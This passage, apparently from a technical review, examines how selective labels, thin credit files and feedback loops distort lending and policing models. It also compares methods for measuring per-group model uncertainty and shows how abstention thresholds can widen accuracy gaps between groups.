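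| After 1 year | 0.470, refuse | 0.485, refuse | 0.477, refuse all but ten |
| After 3 years | 0.470, refuse | 0.485, refuse | 0.488, refuse all but ten |
| After 6 years | 0.470, refuse | 0.485, refuse | 0.500, approve |

In the first case, the bank stops lending to group B and never finds out that it was wrong. In the second, it wrongly approves loans to group B and discovers the mistake within a year, because it can see the defaults. Sampling error in a small group can make the estimated risk too high or too low, but with selective labels the bank sees repayment only on loans it approves, so it corrects the errors that lead to approval and not those that lead to refusal.

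If the bank retrains every year, a group that repays well at first can still have a later run of defaults that pushes its estimated repayment rate below 0.5, after which lending stops for good. With a true repayment rate of 55%, the chance that the bank ever stops lending to the group rises from the earlier 13% to about 17%.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) calls the same pattern in hiring "perpetual underestimation". Firms that learn from past hires may underestimate minority workers by chance and then hire only majority workers, so nobody learns that the estimate was too low. No firm in the model is prejudiced, and when the groups are equally skilled, the result is both unfair and inefficient.

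A model that uses other features will usually approve some members of group B, and their records may improve its estimates for the rest. But this depends on whether the model extrapolates correctly. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank using American credit scores, with applicants who were 80% white and 20% black. The bank wanted to lend to people with at least a 70% chance of repaying, but didn't know what chance each score implied. It first lent only to applicants with scores above a cut-off, fitted a logistic regression to the results and then used that model to decide. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were nearly useless however much data the bank collected.

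Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a bank whose first rule is stricter than the best one can't reach the best one by retraining if every update keeps refusing all the kinds of applicants that the previous rule refused. Some common learning methods behave this way because they change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, which never includes refused applicants.

### Thin credit files

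A bank can also know too little about each person, even if it has records on many members of the group. Credit bureaus' files on people who have borrowed little are called thin files. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) studied their effect on American mortgage lending using credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers from 2009 to 2017. Blattner and Nelson inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and combined all minorities into one category.

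To measure how well credit scores predict default, Blattner and Nelson needed outcomes for people whom lenders had turned down. Over 90% of applicants had another loan or credit card, so the researchers checked whether rejected applicants fell seriously behind on those debts within two years. By this measure, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

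Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, 23% of them from minorities. Training separate models for each group and giving extra weight to the smaller group, the usual remedies for a shortage of examples, hardly changed the gap in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Such differences in the content of people's files, including past defaults and a lack of variety in loans, explained about half of the gap. Less stable incomes may explain part of the rest.

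They then estimated how much the noise matters for lending. To measure the risk of applicants near the cut-off, they used the timing of official examinations of whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so defaults on the extra loans show the risk of people the banks would otherwise have refused. These borrowers defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which gives no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

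In the resulting model of the market, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants. Lenders approved about 35% of them, compared with over 50% of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points, about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people who deserved a loan. For low-income applicants, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also expose bad risks that lenders now approve.

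These estimates rest on assumptions, including normally distributed noise and perfect competition among lenders, and they hold each group's underlying risk constant. The evidence that thin files make scores less accurate is more direct. Blattner and Nelson suggest that the problem, which they call "credit score hysteresis", may perpetuate itself because people who can't borrow don't build up the records that would help them borrow later. If they are right, a bank needs fuller files on the people it already knows about, and adding more thin files would not help much.

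### Policing and too much observation

In policing, past decisions can lead police to watch a group too much. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use an urn of coloured balls to model software that uses records of past crime to assign patrols. Suppose a red ball stands for a recorded crime in the east of a city and a black ball for one in the west. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

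When crime is equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black, the long-run share of patrols in the east averages 60% and is usually within five points of that, even though the districts have the same crime rate. When crime rates differ even slightly, every patrol eventually goes to the district with the higher rate. For example, if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to the east and 11% of visits to the west, all patrols end up in the west.

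Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with drug crime figures from Oakland, California. If police had patrolled in proportion to estimated drug use, they would have spent 57% of their time in the district with the most recorded incidents and 43% in the district with the second most. In the model, the first district's share rose towards 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

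A bank that has shut out a group has too few loan records for that group, but those records still measure how often borrowers repaid. Police have plenty of records, but the number of crimes they record depends on both how much crime occurs and how much they patrol. More patrols in the same pattern would not separate these two effects.

The software can correct for uneven patrols by discarding more of the crimes discovered where police spend more time. If police spend 90% of their time in one district and 10% in the other, it should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. With this change, the urn model learned the correct proportions, and a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, fluctuated around them. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it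 might fail if discovery or reporting varies by area, and there is good evidence that reporting does vary.

### Fairness corrections on an incomplete sample

Selective labels can also mislead a bank trying to treat groups equally. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants who would repay, half with high credit scores and half with low ones. In the past, officers approved all the high scorers, but only 400 of the 500 low scorers in group A and 100 of the 500 in group B.

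| Applicants who would repay | High score | Low score | Share with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Group A, in the bank's records | 500 | 400 | 56% |
| Group B, everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Group B, in the bank's records | 500 | 100 | 83% |

A new rule that approves only high scorers would accept half the good borrowers in each group, so it would satisfy equal opportunity. But in the records it appears to accept 83% of good borrowers in group B and only 56% in group A. If the bank tried to correct this apparent bias by also approving five-eighths of A's low scorers, A's rate in the records would rise to 83%. Among all applicants, however, the bank would then accept 81% of good borrowers in group A and 50% in group B, a gap of 31 points against the group that the officers had treated more harshly.

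Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that a rule adjusted to be fair on the records can remain unfair to one group in the full population, and that this can happen quite generally. They call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that past decision-makers accepted less promising candidates from the other group than from the disadvantaged one.

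Researchers used police records of pedestrians stopped and searched under a New York policy to train a model to predict who was carrying a weapon. They adjusted the model so that, among those stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. Across the city's population, they estimated that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people who were white, 14 to 15% who were black and 20% who were white Hispanic. The estimate assumes that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped resemble other residents in everything else the police recorded. This is doubtful, because the police also recorded their reasons for suspicion.

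Kallus and Zhou propose giving more weight to recorded people whose counterparts were usually left out of the records. In the lending example, each low scorer in B's records would count as five people and each one in A's as 1.25, which restores the true share of high scorers in both groups. The bank can calculate these weights if it kept the files of everyone it refused. But the method works only if the officers' decisions depended on nothing but recorded information and chance. If they also relied on something they saw in an interview, the low scorers they approved may not be typical of low scorers in general. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow the answer to a range. The method would also fail if the officers had refused every low scorer in group B, because the records would contain none to reweight.

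Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, work out how errors in these predictions distort a comparison between groups. For the gap in the share of applicants who would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A),

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and ε is the average prediction error among those people. Suppose the bank underestimates repayment by ten percentage points among refused applicants in both groups, but refuses 60% of group B and 20% of group A. Group B will then look four points worse, relative to A, than it really is. Equal errors distort the comparison because the bank has to guess more of B's outcomes.

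### Lending in order to learn

Reweighting and prediction can only reuse existing records, whereas the trial loans in the first table produced new ones. Approving some people partly to learn from the result is called exploration. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a bank with enough data can find the best rule if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The chance can be small, and the approvals need not be random, since approving every hundredth applicant would also work. They recommend approving everyone who seems likely to repay and exploring only among the rest.

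Lee and colleagues place this idea in a wider account of uncertainty. They distinguish six kinds:

| Kind of uncertainty | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Desired state | How much of the existing inequality should we try to correct? |
| Representation | How far do our records differ from the population? |
| Measurement | How well do the features measure what we want to know? |
| Model | How close is our model to the best one? |
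| Prediction | How uncertain is the estimate for this applicant? |
| Feedback | What would have happened if we had decided differently? |

Lee and colleagues use "model uncertainty" in a narrower sense than the one used here, which also includes any prediction or feedback uncertainty the bank could reduce by making more loans. They class desired state uncertainty as reducible because people can learn more about the causes and effects of inequality, but they accept that the final judgement is partly subjective.

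They argue that applicants from a minority should not suffer because a model is unsure about them, especially when past exclusion is the reason. One rule that they describe approves an applicant if

p̂ + Δ > threshold,

where p̂ is the estimated chance of repaying and Δ measures the uncertainty around it. This is the reverse of the cautious rule discussed earlier, which subtracted a standard error. If Δ is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, an estimate of 0.45 based on 100 loans has a Δ of about 0.10, and the bank approves. The same estimate based on 10,000 loans has a Δ of about 0.01, and the bank refuses.

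Lee and colleagues compared five approaches on simulated loan applications, retraining a logistic regression every quarter. Three explored by setting aside some loans for applicants in an uncertain middle range, choosing the applicants at random, by their chance of repaying, or from those whose confidence intervals included the threshold. The other two did not explore, but one of them, "counterfactual utility", changed the model's training objective to include the estimated results of loans that the bank had refused.

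In the main experiments, with moderate historical and measurement bias, counterfactual utility narrowed the gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit. The other four approaches performed similarly to one another, so these results are weak evidence for approving more people where uncertainty is high. In a larger set of simulations in the appendix, however, counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable approach, and it gave some of the largest gaps between groups when a biased proxy replaced one of the features. Exploration weighted by the chance of repayment was the most profitable in nearly every setting, but no approach was always the fairest. The two targeted kinds of exploration usually gave smaller gaps in approval rates than no exploration.

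The simulated bank also started with a quarter in which it knew the outcome for every applicant, an advantage real banks lack. The formulas for counterfactual utility are inconsistent. The definition penalises the bank for refusing a good borrower, but the training formula adds the profit expected from refused applicants, which rewards the model for raising its estimates of them. If the training formula isn't a misprint, it might help to explain the low profits.

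### Objections to exploration

Exploration costs money when the doubtful applicants turn out to be bad risks. Suppose the bank gains $1,000 from each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, which fits its threshold of 0.5. If only 45% of group B would repay, ten trial loans a year lose $1,000 a year on average. If 55% would repay, the bank forgoes $10,000 a year by refusing all 100 applicants. The bank would explore much more under the confidence-interval rule. Starting from 47 repayments in 100 loans and a true rate of 45%, it would typically make about 360 more loans before refusing the group, and lose about $36,000.

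Lee and colleagues reply that a bank can explore only in uncertain cases and decide how much to explore based on how much risk it will accept. They add that refusing good borrowers is also costly, though the cost doesn't appear in the accounts. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) supports their argument with a method that limits the share of approvals that turn out badly. The method reduced disparities between groups on the Adult and German Credit datasets with minimal loss of utility. But Lee and colleagues note that in experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, policies with random exploration did not overtake fixed rules until the fiftieth round of decisions.

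Randomness may also be unfair to individuals, because two people with identical files may get different decisions. Lee and colleagues concede that this could breach European non-discrimination law. They also cite research showing that people judge random procedures partly by how familiar the procedures are. If a bank randomizes only among applicants it would otherwise refuse, nobody who seems likely to repay loses a loan by chance, but the bank still treats similar applicants in that group differently. The stakes are higher in criminal justice, where Kilbertus and colleagues describe releasing defendants by coin flip as unacceptable.

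The confidence-interval rule uses no lottery, but it can approve one applicant and refuse another with the same estimated chance of repaying. Lee and colleagues argue that this differs from affirmative action because the rule depends on uncertainty, not group membership. That defence is stronger when the uncertainty comes from an applicant's own thin credit file than when the bank calculates it separately for each group, as in the example above. Lee and colleagues leave open whether such rules are legal and don't claim that their methods would satisfy regulators.

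## How model uncertainty is measured for each group

A bank that wants to treat applicants differently when its predictions about them are uncertain has to measure that uncertainty for each applicant. When it looked only at an applicant's group, the standard error of the group's repayment rate was enough. Models that also use income, debts and many other features rarely have such a simple formula for uncertainty. The bank can instead train many models that its records support about equally well and measure how much their predictions disagree. Researchers do this in three main ways, which can give different uncertainty estimates for the same person.

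### Retraining on resampled records

Resampling requires only a dataset and a training procedure. The bank first sets some cases aside for testing. It then draws a new training set, called a bootstrap sample, at random and with replacement from the remaining records. The sample is the same size as the set it is drawn from, but some records appear several times and others not at all. The bank trains a model on the sample and records the decision for every test case. It repeats these steps from the sampling onward, typically 50 to 200 times.

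Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, summarise the results by self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples make the same decision about a person. If *B*₁ of *B* models approve an applicant and *B*₀ refuse, the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

Cooper and colleagues usually train 101 models. An applicant whom all 101 approve has a self-consistency of 1, one whom 18 refuse scores 0.70, and an even split gives about 0.5. Suppose the bank considers only an applicant's group, and borrowers in group B repaid 55 of their 100 loans. About 13% of bootstrap samples would put the group's repayment rate below 0.5, and models trained on those samples would refuse everyone in B. Each member of B would therefore have a self-consistency of 1 − 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 0.77. If group A had the same repayment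 rate over 10,000 loans, its members would score almost exactly 1.

In the COMPAS data on reoffending, about half of the test cases scored under 0.7 with random forests. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, so chance largely determined what the model predicted for them. White and non-white defendants had almost the same distribution of scores. In the Adult income data, most people scored above 0.9, but men scored lower than women. Cooper and colleagues measure such differences as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. The distance was 0.127 between the sexes in Adult and 0.007 between the racial groups in COMPAS.

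Men probably have lower self-consistency scores in Adult because more of them have estimates near the cut-off. *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the dataset in which 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned over $50,000. A shortage of men can't explain their lower scores, since they outnumber women by about two to one. Self-consistency depends on both the estimate's distance from the cut-off and its precision. An applicant from group A whose estimate was exactly 0.5 would score about 0.5, even though that estimate has a standard error of only 0.005. A low score therefore means that a decision is unstable, but the estimate behind it may be quite precise.

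Cooper and colleagues also averaged error rates over many models. They trained several million on COMPAS, Adult, two credit datasets, Californian census data, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. Before they applied any method for making models fairer, the groups' average error rates were close in nearly every case, with Adult one of two exceptions. With logistic regression on COMPAS, for example, the false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white ones. Individual models trained on the same data often had very different gaps, so researchers who compare only a handful of models may mistake one model's peculiarities for unfairness.

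The claim that these benchmarks are nearly fair needs some caution because the error rates behind it look unusually low. For random forests on Adult, Cooper and colleagues report false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, while Chen and colleagues found 44.8% and 38.8%. The two sets of figures would roughly agree if Cooper and colleagues had divided the number of missed high earners by the whole group rather than by its high earners. If they did the same for COMPAS, the usual false positive rates would be about 29% and 21%, a gap of eight points instead of two. The finding that individual models vary widely doesn't depend on which denominator they used.

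Self-consistency can be calculated without outcomes for the test cases, so the bank could measure it even for applicants it refused. But the models still learn from recorded labels, and if those are biased, the models can agree on a wrong decision. Cooper and colleagues also vary only the training sample and keep the features, model family and settings fixed, so their measure leaves out uncertainty about those choices. Resampling can't add kinds of people who are missing from the records, and if none of group B's 100 loans went to a seasonal worker, no bootstrap sample will include a seasonal worker from that group.

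### Comparing about equally accurate models

Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. To measure it, the bank needs a baseline model, usually its most accurate one, and a tolerance, such as one percentage point of error. The competing models are all those in the chosen family whose error is within that tolerance of the baseline's. Marx and colleagues proposed two measures:

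- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions any single competing model would change.

Suppose there are 100 applicants and three competing models. The first reverses the baseline's decisions on applicants 1 to 10, the second on applicants 11 to 20, and the third on applicants 6 to 10. Ambiguity is 20%, because 20 applicants could have received a different decision. Discrepancy is 10%, because no single replacement would change more than ten decisions. A real family may contain infinitely many models, so Marx and colleagues use optimization to find the extremes, which they can do exactly for linear models. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) builds on these measures and proposes equalizing only the errors in ambiguous cases.

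*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the approach to risk scores by finding the lowest and highest score that any competing model would give each person. In its tests, the rearrest data had the highest discrepancy, but the sleep apnoea data had the highest ambiguity. The results also varied considerably depending on whether "equally good" meant having a similar average penalty, AUC or calibration.

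The bank can calculate ambiguity separately for each group, but a tolerance for overall error barely limits how much predictions for a small group can change. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the records and the baseline is right for 75% of its members. A model that reversed all of the baseline's decisions about B would be right for only 25%, but overall error would rise by just half a percentage point. If the model family is flexible enough to include such a model, everyone in group B counts as ambiguous. A separate tolerance for each group would avoid this, but with 100 loans from B, the standard error of B's accuracy is about four points, too large to tell which models are within one point of the baseline.

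Ambiguity also doesn't measure how often the models disagree. A person whose prediction changes under one competing model in a million counts as ambiguous, but could have a self-consistency of almost 1. Cooper and colleagues add that researchers who study multiplicity tend to look for ways to choose one model from the set, which in their view moves the arbitrariness into that choice. Biased labels affect this method too. The bank judges accuracy by its records, so a model that predicted actual repayment might look too inaccurate to be included.

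### Splitting uncertainty with entropy

The two methods so far count changed decisions. A third uses the models' predicted probabilities and is meant to separate model uncertainty from noise. The models can be an ensemble or can come from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each random draw of the weights gives another model.

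The method measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The standard split, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, describe it, has three steps:

1. Average the models' predictions and take the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty.
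2. Take the entropy of each model's prediction and average the results, which gives the aleatoric uncertainty, or noise.
3. Subtract the noise from the total, which leaves the model uncertainty.

The table applies this to four applicants and adds their self-consistency, assuming many models and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Estimates of the chance of repaying | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Model uncertainty (bits) | Self-consistency |
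|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Half 0.49, half 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| Half 0.60, half 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1 |

The first two applicants have the same average prediction, 0.5. For one, every model predicts 0.5, so all the uncertainty is noise. For the other, half the models predict close to 0 and half close to 1, so half must be badly wrong, and about 0.71 of the 1 bit of total uncertainty is model uncertainty. The last two rows show that the measures can differ widely. Models whose predictions differ by only two percentage points can be evenly split between approving and rejecting someone, while models whose predictions differ by 38 points may all approve.

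Entropy can also make the effect of scarce data look tiny. If the bank's estimates for group B average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, model uncertainty is about 0.007 bits and noise is about 0.99 bits. Even so, the bank would wrongly refuse the whole group in 13% of samples. For group A, with a standard deviation of 0.005, model uncertainty is about 0.00007 bits. An auditor who subtracted one group's figure from the other's would see almost no gap, even though B's is about a hundred times as large.

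### Comparing groups' average uncertainty

Kuzucu and colleagues turn such estimates into fairness measures, using variance instead of entropy. For each person, model uncertainty is the variance of the models' predicted probabilities *p*, and noise is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Both are summed over the two possible outcomes. They average each quantity over each group and divide the minority group's average by the majority group's. They count a model as unfair if the ratio differs from 1 by more than 0.2.

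On artificial data, this test and the usual ones can disagree. In one dataset, a model was correct for 95% of each group, but its estimate of noise was 4.7 times as high for one group as for the other. In another, the two groups' uncertainties were within 5% of each other, but the model was correct for 93% of one group and 74% of the other.

The next table shows some of their results on real data. The ratios put the first-named group on top.

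| Data | Groups | Number of people | Ratio for model uncertainty | Ratio for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black and White | 3,175 and 2,103 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| COMPAS | Women and men | 1,175 and 4,997 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| COMPAS | Under 25 and over 45 | 1,347 and 1,293 | 4.35 | 3.36 |
| Adult | Black and White | 2,817 and 25,933 | 151 | 1.00 |
| Adult | Women and men | 9,872 and 20,380 | 521 | 1.00 |
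| Depression videos, sound only | Women and men | 639 and 322 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

In COMPAS, model uncertainty was higher for Black defendants than for White ones, and higher for men than for women, even though the dataset had more records for Black defendants and for men. Kuzucu and colleagues conclude that looking only at the number of records can be misleading. In the depression data, they attribute women's higher uncertainty to the way the dataset's creators shortened videos longer than 596 seconds. Videos by depressed women averaged 71 seconds over the limit, so they lost the most footage. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the model on full-length videos, and the gap disappeared when the model used pictures as well as sound.

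The very large ratios for the Adult dataset deserve little weight. Model uncertainty for White people was about 0.0000006, and dividing by a number so close to zero can make a trivial difference look enormous. The noise estimates of about 0.01 are also hard to believe, because they would be right only if the model misclassified at most a few per cent of people, and it misclassified 13% of women and 27% of men.

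The same check raises doubts about the COMPAS result. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its chance of error is never more than 2*p*(1 − *p*), the quantity that Kuzucu and colleagues use for total uncertainty. Their averages therefore imply error rates of at most 23% for Black defendants and 16% for White defendants. The actual rates were 30% and 32%, so the model was overconfident about both groups, and more so about White defendants. The higher ratio for Black defendants may reflect this greater overconfidence about White defendants rather than noisier or scarcer information about Black defendants.

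Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that their measures might also detect biased labels, but leave this to future experiments. They warn that training a model to equalise its estimated uncertainties would not necessarily change the real ones. They also point out that a group's average can hide important differences among its members.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

If the split worked well, the bank could use it to determine whether group B needed more loan records or better features. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition and other tasks without protected groups, and it gives several reasons not to rely on the split alone.

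Estimates of model uncertainty and estimates of noise tend to rise and fall together. *Position*, the paper on language-model agents, cites rank correlations between them of 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods, taken from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). The 2024 paper also compared estimates of noise with disagreement among the people who labelled the images, and for almost every method the correlation was only 0.37 to 0.46. Estimates from one method, Mahalanobis, did not correlate with the labellers' disagreement. The paper treats this as a strength, because a measure of model uncertainty should not respond to noise, and suggests pairing the method with a separate estimate of noise.

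A high correlation between estimated model uncertainty and noise does not always mean the estimates are wrong. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a theorem that accurate estimates must be highly correlated if noisy cases are also hard to learn. This could easily happen in lending, where a group with few past borrowers may also have thin credit files. A better test is whether a change in one kind of uncertainty alters the estimate of the other. By that test, training made a large difference in one comparison, where the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

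Christensen and colleagues show that part of the problem is arithmetic, because the number of models in an ensemble can limit the share of uncertainty attributed to the models. Suppose four of five models put an applicant's chance of default at zero and the fifth puts it at 10%. The entropy split gives 0.094 bits of noise and 0.048 bits of model uncertainty, although the only sign of doubt is that one model disagrees. No other five predictions with the same average would give model uncertainty a larger share. With 100 models, two could predict certain default and 98 certain repayment, which would give the same average with no noise. For *N* models, this limit applies where noise is below 1/*N* bits. Confident predictions fall in that range, and larger networks tend to make more of them.

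In their image experiments, the share of uncertainty that the split assigned to the model fell to about 20% in the largest networks, but adding models to the ensemble raised it. If a bank moved to a larger network, its measured model uncertainty about group B might therefore fall even if it had made no new loans to the group. Comparisons between groups may be less affected than the absolute figures. When Kuzucu and colleagues changed the size of their network, the estimates changed but the order of the groups apparently did not.

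Disagreement between models also does not measure estimator bias, as Jiménez and colleagues argued. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on 13 datasets that combined real features with artificial outcomes, so the correct uncertainty was known. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible answers better than the full expected error, because they missed systematic errors in the model's predictions. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. The study did not compare groups, but the same weakness would hide a shared model's error about seasonal workers in group B, because retrained versions of the model would mostly agree.

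Separating model uncertainty from ambiguity seems to work better when a model learns each from different information. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the variance of an ensemble was related to prediction errors, while a separately learned ambiguity score was not. That score matched human disagreement, but only in datasets that recorded how people had disagreed. Loan records have no comparable information because each loan has only one outcome. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) also cautions that the theoretically recommended measure for a task may not perform best.

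The bank can test its uncertainty measure by changing the data. If it removes half of group B's records and retrains, measured model uncertainty should rise for B. If the bank predicts from group membership alone, the variance should double. If it hides an informative feature from the model, the estimate of noise should rise. The bank can't rely on a measure that fails these tests to decide whether it needs data on more borrowers or better information about them.

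### Fairness tests for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, so researchers can include its confidence in a fairness test. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness, and the model completes a statement about whom the pronoun refers to.

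Their measure, UCerF, first converts the entropy of the answer into a certainty *c* between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores *D* = *c* and a wrong one *D* = −*c*, so a confident mistake gets the lowest score. The fairness of a pair is

U = 1 − ½ |*D*₁ − *D*₂|,

and the model's result is the average over all pairs. In the example, the model Falcon-40B answered "nurse" both times, with a certainty of 0.897 for "her" and almost zero for "his". A test that counts errors would find no difference, but UCerF gives the pair only 0.55.

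Wang and colleagues tested ten open models on an existing set of sentences, WinoBias, and on 31,756 new sentences that GPT-4o wrote and human annotators checked. On WinoBias, Mistral-7B ranked fourth for accuracy and fifth for equalized odds, but ninth under UCerF, because its confidence was high when it made stereotyped mistakes. Pythia-1B was the least accurate model on both sets, but it ranked first under UCerF on the new set because its confidence was low with either pronoun. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend considering accuracy alongside UCerF. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rankings are of little use for judging current models.

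UCerF can also miss stereotyping in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person. No answer is correct there, so the formula uses *D* = *c* whichever occupation the model chooses. A model that always took "he" to be the physician and "she" to be the nurse, with equal confidence, would get a perfect score.

The test doesn't separate model uncertainty from noise either, because it uses the probabilities of a single model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares answers from different language models (its "self-consistency" differs from Cooper and colleagues' measure). Among the 5% of answers with the lowest estimated noise, models disagreed significantly more when the answer was wrong, so disagreement revealed confident errors that a single model's uncertainty did not. The experiments did not concern fairness.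 Language models that had learned the same stereotype from similar text would probably agree on the biased answer.

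## What happens when uncertain predictions are withheld or flagged

A bank that can estimate how uncertain its predictions are can stop acting on the most uncertain ones. In selective classification, the bank chooses an uncertainty threshold, lets the model decide the cases below it and sends the rest to a loan officer. The share of cases that the model decides is its coverage. Lower coverage usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, because models tend to be right more often when they are confident. However, accuracy may not improve for every group.

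### How one threshold affects two groups

Suppose the bank scores its confidence in each prediction as

confidence = ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the outcome it predicts. The score is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.5 when *p* is 0.73, and 1 when *p* is 0.88. A prediction's margin is its score if it turns out to be right, and minus its score if it turns out to be wrong. With a threshold of 1, the bank withholds every prediction whose margin lies between −1 and 1.

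Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

| Threshold | A: model decides | A: correct when it decides | B: model decides | B: correct when it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no abstention) | 100% | 84% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% | 63% | 64% |
| 1 | 52% | 96% | 33% | 68% |

At a threshold of 1, a loan officer has to decide two-thirds of group B's cases but less than half of group A's. The model's remaining decisions are more accurate in both groups, but the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 24 points to about 27. If group B's curve were centred on −0.25, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would lower the model's accuracy for B from 40% to 32%.

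The accuracy gap persists because the model is overconfident about group B. Predictions made with 88% confidence are right 88% of the time in group A but only 62% of the time in group B. The threshold depends on this confidence, so many wrong predictions about B pass it. The bank could easily miss this because, if B supplied 1% of the cases, overall accuracy would rise from 84% to 95%.

### Tests of abstention

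In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets. They grouped cases by the correct answer and by a feature that gives a misleading clue to that answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to recognise blond hair, which was associated with being female. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men.

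Overall accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained little or lost. In CelebA, accuracy for this group started below 50% and fell further. In MultiNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are logically related, halving the share of examples the model answered raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

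These results depend mainly on low initial accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

Even a group that starts above 50% accuracy may gain less from abstention than it should. The benchmark is a hypothetical system that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the real one but chooses which to keep without regard to group. Abstention removes borderline predictions first, so the worst-performing group can match this benchmark only if it has enough borderline predictions relative to its errors. In the lending example, group B starts with 2.5 times group A's error rate but has only 1.6 times as many borderline predictions, so it gains less than it would under the benchmark.

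This suggests improving the model before adding an abstention threshold. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to minimise error in the group where it was highest. Abstention then raised the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at close to the even-handed rate. This retraining requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about protected groups. CelebA was the only dataset whose groups divided people by a protected characteristic, and its blond men were both rare and exceptions to a pattern the model had learned. So the results don't show that rarity alone would have the same effect.

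More recent tests suggest that the effect depends on the data and on how the developer measures confidence. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that match images to text descriptions, setting thresholds to withhold about a fifth of predictions. The groups were types of image background, not people. On pictures of birds against land or water, a confidence score that compares the model's top two answers left the share of predictions kept for one group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. A score based on the top answer alone reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points.

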